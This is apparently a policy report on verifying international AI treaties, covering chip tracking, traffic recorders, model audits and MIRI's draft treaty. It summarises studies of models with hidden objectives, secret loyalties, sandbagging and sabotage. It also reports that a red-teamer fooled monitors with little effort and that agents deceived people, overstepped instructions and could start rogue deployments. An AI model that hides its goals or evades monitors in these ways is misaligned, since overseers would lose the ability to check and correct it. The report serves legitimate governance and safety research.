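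If 10% of the intervals were false, a sample of 30 would include at least one about 96% of the time. If only 1% were false, the chance would fall to 26%, and raising it to 95% would mean rerunning about 260 intervals, a quarter of the whole run. Baker and colleagues would therefore add tests that take little compute, so inspectors can apply them to every interval. Rerunning even 30 intervals would take 1.44 million chip-hours, or two months at a trusted data center with 1,000 chips.

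In their version of this data center, Southland supplies and operates the chips so that it can rely on the results. Northland controls the room around them. Its guards block outside communication, supervise the operators, search people as they leave and limit how much information comes out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative prefers a neutral site that the parties build and secure together. In 2025, both reports listed this data center as something states still needed to develop.

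The same site could run whatever tests the agreement requires of the finished model, including tests of its goals. Southland can keep its test questions secret so that the developer doesn't train the model to pass them. Fixed test programs are the safest for Northland, but someone has to foresee every problem. Human experts could follow up on odd results, but they would remember what they saw. AI agents might eventually do this work instead, because the parties could erase their memory afterward.

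The inspectors learn the cluster's location and size, roughly how much computing it did, and whether the samples and tests passed, without seeing the weights, the data or the training method. There is precedent for disclosing a location that could become a military target, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Southland would detect violations almost as well as if it read the training code, while learning little more than it would from counting chips. That could be enough for a deal on how developers train models. For a deal on goals, the result would be no more reliable than the tests used.

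### Recording traffic without a trusted chip

Each side has reason to fear that the other has tampered with the recording equipment. Inspection can't fully rule this out, because an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody can examine them all without destroying the chip. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, there is also no known way to prove that two such chips are identical, so inspectors who take one apart learn little about the others.

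*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a recorder that doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips. It sits where the data center connects to the outside world and hashes everything that enters or leaves. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the original traffic.

Each side supplies some of the recorder's parts and watches the other side's parts using optical splitters, which are pieces of glass that send a copy of the light in one fiber down another. Northland uses one splitter to confirm that only hashes go to Southland, and Southland uses another to confirm that Northland hasn't changed the hashes. A splitter contains no processor, so neither side can hide a malicious program in it.

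The recorder also makes it harder to hide messages in the traffic. Every packet has fields that the sender can fill in freely and could use to carry a message. The recorder overwrites these fields with random numbers and sends packets out on a fixed schedule. To produce the random numbers, each side picks a number and sends the other a hash of it. Both sides then reveal their numbers, and the recorder combines them. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

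Later, the inspectors pick some hashes, and the owner sends the matching traffic to a secure facility. Computers there repeat the work and check that it produces the same hash. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total traffic. If the owner has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record about 96% of the time.

Short messages pose a risk to the owner, because Southland could identify them by hashing every likely candidate until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens (the word fragments that make up a model's text).

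Their results are estimates, since they have not built the recorder. A data center with 100,000 chips would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. They estimate that the drives would cost about 22.5 million euros, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center, and expect better data handling to greatly reduce the total. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, far below the 100 gigabits a second that a typical data center link carries. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because other engineers have run traffic-cleaning hardware on links that fast, and the German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar recording devices.

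The design has more serious limits. Cankaya and colleagues planned it for data centers that answer customers' requests, so it would not replace the taps and reruns in Northland's training run. It also makes the results of hidden computing hard to get out, but doesn't prevent the computing itself. Even this protection works only if all data leaving the building must pass through the recorder, which takes guards and physical inspections to ensure. The inspectors still need a facility they trust for the reruns.

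The largest gap comes from reruns that don't match exactly. If inspectors accept small differences, those differences could carry hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way in the worst case, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. The remedy is software that gives identical results every time, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released such software in 2026. If it works across a whole data center, it would close most of the gap.

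### Finding data centers that nobody reported

None of this helps with a data center that the inspectors don't know about. The most promising approach is to track the chips, because so few companies can make them. ASML and TSMC have near-monopolies, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and keep it subject to random checks until its owner destroys it. This registry would need a reliable way to identify each chip, such as a secret key inside it. A cheaper option is to coat the chip with glitter glue and photograph the pattern, which is very hard to copy.

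A chip can also give evidence of where it is. A server at a known location sends it a coded question and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

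Tracking new chips does not locate those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It had matched just 15% of the total to particular buildings, though it had looked only at large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of the other 4.5 million but leave about a million unaccounted for. That remainder is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. If states tracked every new chip after the agreement began, inspectors would need to search for old ones only once, at the start.

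Satellites can find large data centers without the host country's help, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, software that examined satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites have cooling equipment much like a hospital's or hotel's. Satellites are therefore best for listing sites to inspect.

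Electricity records show how much power a site uses and whether it runs day and night, as data centers do. Aluminum smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, so the records alone can't prove that a site is doing AI work. Inspectors also need the power company to hand over the records, and a government that is hiding a data center may not allow that.

Informants can reveal what a building is for, which satellites and power records cannot. Sales records and building permits can also point to a site. But smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer documents, so this evidence becomes scarcer at the same sizes where satellites stop being useful.

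Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owner made no effort to hide them. They can't rule out that an owner who tried could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 10,000 figure is based on one public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

A data center with 10,000 chips is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. If each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak, the data center can perform 10^25 operations in 29 days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, as Ansari notes. As developers find ways to get the same abilities from less computing, inspectors will need to find smaller sites.

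### How soon these methods could work

In July 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimated which agreements states could already verify and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
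| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that states could already verify resemble older ones about coal, steel or nuclear energy. Sharing is politically limited because the giver must accept some risk of misuse, and better technology would reduce that risk only slightly. Agreements on weapons remain hard to verify because weapons move around and armies don't want foreigners examining them.

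Rules for data centers depend most on new investment. Harack and colleagues see two routes. States could adopt the first fairly quickly because it uses the confidential computing already in leading chips. The second uses new network devices, which they think engineers might design and install in as little as several months of focused work, though they say the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are unknown. Both routes need the neutral data center. Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

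Ansari, who rates 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use, is less optimistic. Physical inspections, cloud companies' records and rough power monitoring are ready now, and chip registries and location checks could follow soon. But the methods a treaty would need most still require research. These include counting operations on the chip, proving how a developer trained a model, and using confidential computing to certify what a cluster ran. Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

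The two assessments agree that nobody can verify compliance with rules for data centers today. They differ most on confidential computing. Ansari writes that it can't yet cover several AI chips working together, which would make it useless for a large training run. This claim may be out of date, because it comes from an earlier report that also said Nvidia planned to add this ability to its next generation of chips. Ansari's doubts about security are harder to dismiss, because Baker and colleagues share them.

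Network devices could avoid the long wait for new chips, but Ansari doesn't rate them separately. They could plausibly be built in several months, since similar equipment already exists. Working out what their recordings prove could take much longer.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful than Ansari about data centers that inspectors already know about. If monitoring leaves doubts, inspectors can insist that the owner switch the chips off, and a shutdown is easy to confirm. They are pessimistic about hidden sites, which are also a problem for the Oxford Martin forecast. If training can spread across many small data centers, as Harack and colleagues assume, inspectors will need to find sites much too small for satellites to detect, and would have to rely on chip records and informants.

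Delay makes this harder, because inspectors may later have to find every chip sold without tracking. Ansari also warns that control over the chip supply works only while a few companies make the chips, and that this concentration may not last much longer than the research takes. Little money was going into that research when Baker and colleagues reviewed it in 2025. They found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one leading family of hardware designs, and another $2 million to $10 million announced for similar work.

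## Testing whether a model has the agreed goals

Checks on chips and networks may one day show Southland how Northland trained a model, but they won't show what the model will try to do once ministries and companies rely on it. A technology holder that signs an agreement about goals might have to prove that the model in use is the one inspectors examined, that its developer trained it on the agreed data and instructions, and that it has the agreed goals.

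### Why a clean record doesn't settle the goals

Hashes and signed hardware records make identity the easiest to prove. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors compute a statistical signature for a model and look for it in the version customers get.

To support the claim about training, the developer would add its written instructions to the saved files that inspectors rerun. Brundage and colleagues reserve cryptographic proof of training for an audit level they considered at least very difficult in January 2026.

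Inspectors can use a hash to check that a model's files haven't changed, but they have no equivalent check for its goals. They can only gather indirect evidence by watching how the model behaves in tests, reading the reasoning it writes, examining its internal activity, and searching the training data for anything that might have taught it a different goal.

A developer can follow the agreed recipe exactly and still produce a model with the wrong goals, because training favors whatever produces high-scoring answers. Suppose the parties agree on a constitution that tells the model to weigh every country's interests equally, and graders reward answers that fit it. One model might learn to weigh them equally, while another might learn to produce whatever graders like and give the same answers as long as a grader was likely to see them. Southland could rerun every step of both training runs and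 find nothing wrong with either.

Inspecting the training data can also miss a bad goal. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites experiments in which models picked up traits from innocuous-looking data, and others in which a hidden trigger emerged from individually harmless examples. Proof that deployed copies are identical to the tested model only lets inspectors apply the test result to every copy. If the test missed a bad goal, every copy has it.

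### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a goal that a developer had hidden in a model. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. First they trained the model on invented documents about reward models' biases, such as supposedly giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. Then they rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which is good evidence that it had learned the general goal and not just a set of habits. They also trained it not to reveal the goal when questioned.

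Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained the model to pursue it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often label. The teams also searched the training data and tried prompts designed to expose the model's goals. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model directly about its goals had a 0% success rate in this work under realistic conditions.

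A technology holder would probably prefer to give foreign inspectors the fourth team's access, because it exposes neither the weights nor the data. The experiment suggests that inspectors with so little access may be unable to check alignment at all. But four teams are a small sample, and they differed in skill and luck as well as access, so the fourth might have succeeded with more time.

The other three teams may also have had an easier task than real inspectors would. The data they searched included the documents that taught the model its objective, and a government with something to hide would try to remove them. When Anthropic later gave AI agents the same problem, along with tools for examining the model's internals and its data, they solved it in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%.

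### What access is worth

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to compare auditing methods on a larger scale. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, from flattering the user to subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behavior from documents describing it and others from sample conversations displaying it. All were then trained in one of two ways not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and each investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

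With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write varied opening passages, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that worked on the model's internals did worse. One altered the internal activity to make the model more honest, and success fell to 22.3%. This was partly because the altered models produced false reports of their own faults, and the agent pursued these false leads.

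This is encouraging for a holder that doesn't want to hand over its weights. An auditor may not need them if she can use the model in ways that public chat services usually block, and Northland could allow that inside a data center both sides trust.

But the results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had hidden the behavior. The hardest models had learned it from sample conversations and were then penalized for admitting it. Success on these averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A government that meant to deceive inspectors would presumably make its model as hard to audit as it could. But inspectors might do better than this agent, which ran on a small model with a short working budget.

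A treaty would need stronger evidence than one correct guess in ten, since a false accusation could end the agreement. The rules in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) come closer to what a state would want before accusing a rival. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. To win outright, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any innocent one was. They also had to support each accusation with evidence the referee found clear enough. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, prompting the models and reading their answers was not enough to identify the sandbaggers.

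Auditors have done better when nobody trained the model to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Anthropic's automated auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who reviewed the output correctly classified all five models within two hours. The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but averaging scores and summarizing thousands of transcripts obscured them.

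### Loyalty to one person or state

Other countries have most reason to fear a model that secretly serves the technology holder, or whoever runs it. Lamerton and Roger built small examples of such models by training three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open Chinese model, to favor one politician. The models encouraged violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views and acting on those views would help the politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

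They then tried five ways of prompting the models to expose the loyalty, giving the auditor progressively more information.

| What the auditor knew | Share of answers that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The kind of conversation that triggers this one | 0% |
| The politician it serves, but not the trigger | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and method |

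The last row is useful to a foreign inspector because she already has a short list of people the model might be loyal to, starting with the other side's head of government, and she can ask thousands of questions. The original models, without the added training, never gave such an answer, so even one would justify a closer look. But when Lamerton and Roger diluted the loyalty examples to about 3% of the training data, none of the five methods exposed anything, even with the politician's name. The loyalty still appeared in more than half of the conversations that met the condition.

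Random testing is unlikely to reveal behavior that only a narrow trigger sets off. Suppose the triggering situation comes up in one ordinary conversation in 100,000, and the model acts on it 70% of the time. An inspector who tried 10,000 random conversations would have about a 7% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI read 100 random conversations from each training set and rate how worrying they were. It picked out planted examples even when they were a small share of the data, though with more false alarms as that share fell. When 3% of the conversations are planted, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

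A careful saboteur could plant far fewer documents. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding that around 250 are enough to insert a simple hidden trigger in a model of up to 13 billion parameters. If a training set of 10 million documents included 250 of these, a sample of 100 would almost certainly miss them all. Inspectors would therefore need to screen the whole set, perhaps with an AI running in the trusted data center so that no foreign official reads the data. A holder that refuses even this screening is withholding the evidence that has worked best against secret loyalties so far.

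### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers use other AI systems to check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. The reasoning can reveal a model's goals. While deciding how to respond to a request, one of the saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues trained wrote that its "actual hidden goal" was to sabotage Anthropic.

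Monitoring a model's written reasoning is an attractive basis for an agreement because inspectors could read the text without having the weights. In the spring of 2026 it also looked fairly sound. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, assessed four American developers. METR found that their most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work.

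By December the outlook was worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute indicating that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models can solve more problems without writing anything down as the initial stage of training improves, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what its reasoning shows. Developers do all of this to make models more capable, so readable reasoning could disappear without anyone meaning to evade inspection.

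An agreement that relied on reading a model's reasoning could therefore stop working even if both sides obeyed it. The parties could guard against this by testing how well each new model does hard tasks without writing out its reasoning. Once a model scored above an agreed threshold, they would stop treating its written reasoning as evidence of its goals.

They could also ban architectures that reason entirely in a model's internal state, and forbid training that makes the written reasoning look good to monitors. Because these rules govern how developers build a model, inspectors could check them much as they would check other claims about training. But obeying such a ban might mean giving up a lot of capability if the forbidden designs turn out to be more capable. The experts interviewed for the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether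 those designs will become dominant.

The institute also warns that frontier models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior, which weakens ordinary tests too. The reasoning is also worth keeping secret, because a rival could train its own model on it. METR (2026) keeps hidden reasoning behind internal barriers, as it does the outputs of unreleased models.

### Assessors who see more than they publish

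If Northland won't show its training to Southland, both might accept an outside assessor who sees everything and publishes only a verdict. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the closest recent example. METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored these models internally, and disclosed some incidents they had not made public.

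A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

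These findings are valuable, but they mostly concern what the agents could do and had done so far. METR did not certify any agent's goals, even with what it called unprecedented access.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the limits of that access from inside the project. Every question needed an obvious connection to the risk of misalignment. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people can't read, and all four companies said they didn't use such designs. But METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When the group could talk to more of their peers, those peers raised considerations the group had missed.

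A treaty could give assessors the right to ask open questions and follow up on the answers. But when evidence has to stay secret, fewer people can find the mistakes in it, and a treaty couldn't fix that as easily.

Publishing only a verdict makes this worse, as another METR review shows. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR agreed in May, but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed largely because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests. If METR had published only a "pass", other governments would not have learned any of this.

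METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows that assessors can publish their reasoning while keeping some evidence secret. METR drew on its earlier review, for which Anthropic had provided five passages missing from the public version of a report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In the updated review, METR tries to indicate where nonpublic evidence influenced its conclusions. If assessors did the same under an international agreement, a country without the technology could at least see which parts of an assessment it was taking on trust.

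An assessor that holds several developers' secrets is also a target. METR uses six levels of confidentiality, gives unreleased models animal codenames, and shows a model's output only to the researchers working on that evaluation. Its staff are not allowed to confirm even that they lack access to something, because that would narrow down what they do have.

Even so, METR had two near misses in the spring of 2026. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of computing over three weeks before METR traced the problem. In May, others probed its systems while a flaw exposed a database that accidentally included sensitive model data. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Those attackers apparently wanted money or access to models, whereas an assessor holding American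 and Chinese secrets would have to withstand both countries' intelligence services.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that show how far current audits are from what a treaty would need. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months with one system, trust most of what the company tells them, and charge perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. At the highest, called "treaty-grade", several independent teams would inspect facilities without warning, take chips apart to look for tampering, and assume the company was trying to deceive them. This might cost several million dollars a year. It was infeasible in January 2026, but Brundage and colleagues thought it might become possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

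Their sample verdict for the highest level is that a developer has obeyed agreed restrictions on fine-tuning a model for dangerous capabilities. A rival might reasonably believe this claim about training after such an inspection. To issue a similar verdict on the model's goals, the same teams would still have to rely on audits like those in AuditBench.

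## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

If inspectors can't establish what goals a model has, states could agree not to build the systems whose goals would matter most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a full draft of such a treaty. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote it in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They propose halting progress toward superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

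The drafters start from the premise that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system. Training automatically sets a model's weights, which can number in the trillions, and no engineer can adjust them afterward to give the model a chosen goal. Developers have also failed at easier problems. When the draft appeared, users could still trick the best models into breaking their rules, and models cheated on tasks and lied to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. The drafters expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

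If they are right, a treaty rule about an AI's goals would be pointless, because neither developers nor inspectors could be sure it had been obeyed. So the draft regulates building AI and sets no alignment target. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove intent. The American plan of 1946 treated uranium enrichment outside the international authority in the same way.

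The drafters consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so their case for a halt doesn't depend on certainty that alignment is as hard as they think. Many researchers think it is easier. The drafters cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, assuming AI that outperforms people at every task.

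The drafters concede that governments don't yet want such an agreement, but some legislators want something close to it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI.

### Limits on training

The draft limits the computation used to train a model, because nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, requires permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allows smaller runs without permission. People may keep using models that exist when the agreement takes effect, and may train them further with up to 10^23 operations.

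The upper limit is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. Even so, MIRI calls the number a gamble, because nobody knows how much computing superintelligence requires. The computing needed for a given ability has fallen about threefold a year, so if the agreement took effect in two years, a model trained at the limit could match one that takes 9 × 10^24 operations today.

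A university lab with 16 H100s would have the largest cluster the draft lets anyone run unmonitored. The chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half its peak speed for low-precision arithmetic, each chip completes about 10^15 operations a second, so all 16 complete about 1.6 × 10^16. They reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, so the lab would need permission for any run longer than about a week. Reaching 10^24 operations would take two years. If the lab bought a seventeenth chip, it would have to declare the cluster and accept monitoring, perhaps by moving the chips to a larger data center and using them remotely.

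Bigger clusters reach the limits much faster, so the draft's timetable has authorities find them first.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |

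For clusters of up to 10,000 chips, each deadline falls shortly before a cluster could finish an illegal run started on the first day. The largest clusters could finish one within hours, but they are hard to hide. Clusters slightly over the 16-chip limit are the hardest to find. One article gives states 120 days to gather them all into declared sites, but the timetable allows two years. MIRI admits that states probably can't monitor clusters that small reliably.

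Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, which would be more dangerous because it could exceed the limit in one to three days.

### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council governs the agreement. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body keeps the register of chips, tests new models and proposes changes to the limits. Its director can change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Either government can veto the body's decisions.

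A company that wants to train a model with 10^23 operations has to submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors visit the data center to check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Training starts once both sides have agreed in writing. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. The technical body can examine the model during the run and order a pause if it finds something worrying.

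*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have given other countries much more power. Its 15-member council consisted of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and made most decisions by simple majority. A conference of all the parties, in which each had one vote, set policy and the budget.

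In the November draft, the Council can amend the agreement without the consent of the other parties, who may send it suggestions and attend a review conference every three years. This arrangement is meant to allow quick decisions and match the distribution of power. But the Council could change the obligations of a country such as Kenya, whose only recourse would be to leave.

The need for unanimity also weakens inspections of the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Any party can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host must then admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Council has to approve each inspection unanimously, so either country could block inspections on its own territory. The draft relies instead on each country's intelligence services, and gives both governments everything the technical body learns.

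The draft treaty also relies on insiders to report violations. People who report hidden chips or illegal training, and their families, would get protection from retaliation. Member states would offer them asylum and treat any contract that forbids such reports as void. Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the agreement. The drafters think this could work because engineers on a secret project may be afraid of superintelligence.

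A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions". It should normally try sanctions first, but it may then resort to sabotage, seizing chips or bombing a data center. The other parties promise not to retaliate if the action is measured. The drafters made the threat explicit to deter attempts to build superintelligence. Neither power seems likely to accept a strike on its own soil, even after signing the treaty.

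### Banning research

Limits on computing power would stop working if researchers kept finding ways to get the same results with less computing. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^24 operations could do after five years what takes 2.4 × 10^26 today. A single advance can also bring a large gain, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

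The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on ways to spread training across many small sites. It also restricts work on the design and manufacture of AI chips. A division of the technical body decides which research to ban or allow under supervision. Nobody in a member country may fund, teach, publish or host banned research, and MIRI explains that these duties would still apply to researchers who move abroad. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, remains legal.

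Companies could keep the secrets they already have but would find it harder to use them. An American company that wanted to train a medium-sized model with an unpublished method would have to show the code to Chinese inspectors. The drafters list leaks and the loss of the American lead among the plan's drawbacks. During a halt, a stolen method would be less useful to a rival, who couldn't legally use it in a large training run. But it would become very valuable if the agreement collapsed, so each side would still have a reason to hide its best work.

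Countries outside the Council would learn much less. They might get a summary of the technical body's tests, and they would have no right to use a model that someone else had trained. If a scientist made a forbidden discovery by accident, she would report it to a secure national agency, which would inform the research division. Every member country would have a representative in that division, but the draft doesn't specify which representatives could read the report.

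Checking that nobody is doing banned research is harder than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help. Eight target secret projects, twelve target companies known to have the relevant skills, five concern monitored chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are probably the most effective ways to find secret projects. An American program that pays people for reporting securities fraud could serve as a model. It has given out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known companies, Scher prefers automated checks. One AI system could read a company's code for signs of banned research, and another could monitor what people ask the company's models to do. Human inspectors would see only the suspicious cases.

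Scher also recommends reviewing the code of every monitored training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but they would want a large cluster to exploit it fully. If all large clusters are monitored, reviewers would find the new method in the code.

Whistleblowing is among the least invasive measures. Scher warns that other measures could help a government repress its opponents, spy on its citizens or suppress legitimate research, but doesn't rank them by intrusiveness. The most intrusive are probably monitoring software on researchers' work devices, sealed workplaces where phones are banned, sting operations and lie detectors. Lie detectors also have little scientific support.

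Secret data centers are the hardest problem for this draft too, and they can be small. About half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips to develop, and the draft lets anyone run twice that much unmonitored. But researchers usually need larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at scale, and larger experiments are easier to detect.

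Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, twenty years at the 10% level would produce about as much progress as two ordinary years, enough to get the same results with a ninth of the computing. The technical body could offset that by lowering the limits. Both the guess and the assumption of a proportional slowdown are very uncertain.

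AI that does research could change this calculation, because a secret project could use it in place of human experts, who are scarce and can be monitored. Anyone with the weights can copy an AI researcher, so the project would then need only chips. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to speed progress toward superintelligence much. If the models in use when the agreement starts can do that, inspectors will have to monitor what people use them for, and the drafters warn that such monitoring might become impossible.

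### What other countries get

All members would benefit from the halt if it prevented a catastrophe. They could also own AI chips and run existing models on them under supervision. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but they would need the Council's unanimous approval to sell the machines that make chips, since the buyer could build its own chip industry and then leave the treaty.

MIRI adds that members should get time on the coalition's computers for socially useful work, and that richer members should give poorer ones technical and financial help. The draft's articles don't guarantee either. They also leave the best existing models with the companies that own them. A country without the technology could run open models or pay those companies for access to theirs, so it would get supervised computing but no claim on the income from AI.

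Countries that stayed out would lose access to new chips and might face sanctions or a ban on selling AI services to members. The coalition could sabotage or attack forbidden projects in those countries. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its chip-making equipment before leaving. These terms would bind Brazil much more firmly than the United States, which no coalition could easily force to hand over its data centers. The drafters acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

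### What would end the halt

The articles contain no condition for ending the halt. The agreement has unlimited duration, and the limits stay unless the Council loosens them or lets the technical body do so. The drafters suggest elsewhere that ending the halt might be justified if alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems and there were an established consensus that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would also have strong controls against misuse, and a single project under global monitoring would build the superintelligence.

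The drafters' own argument undermines the firmest-sounding of these conditions, a track record. If the hardest problems appear only in systems too capable to control, years of success with weaker systems would be poor evidence about those problems. The technical body could allow larger training runs for safety evaluations, but a run large enough to settle the question might produce a system too capable to control.

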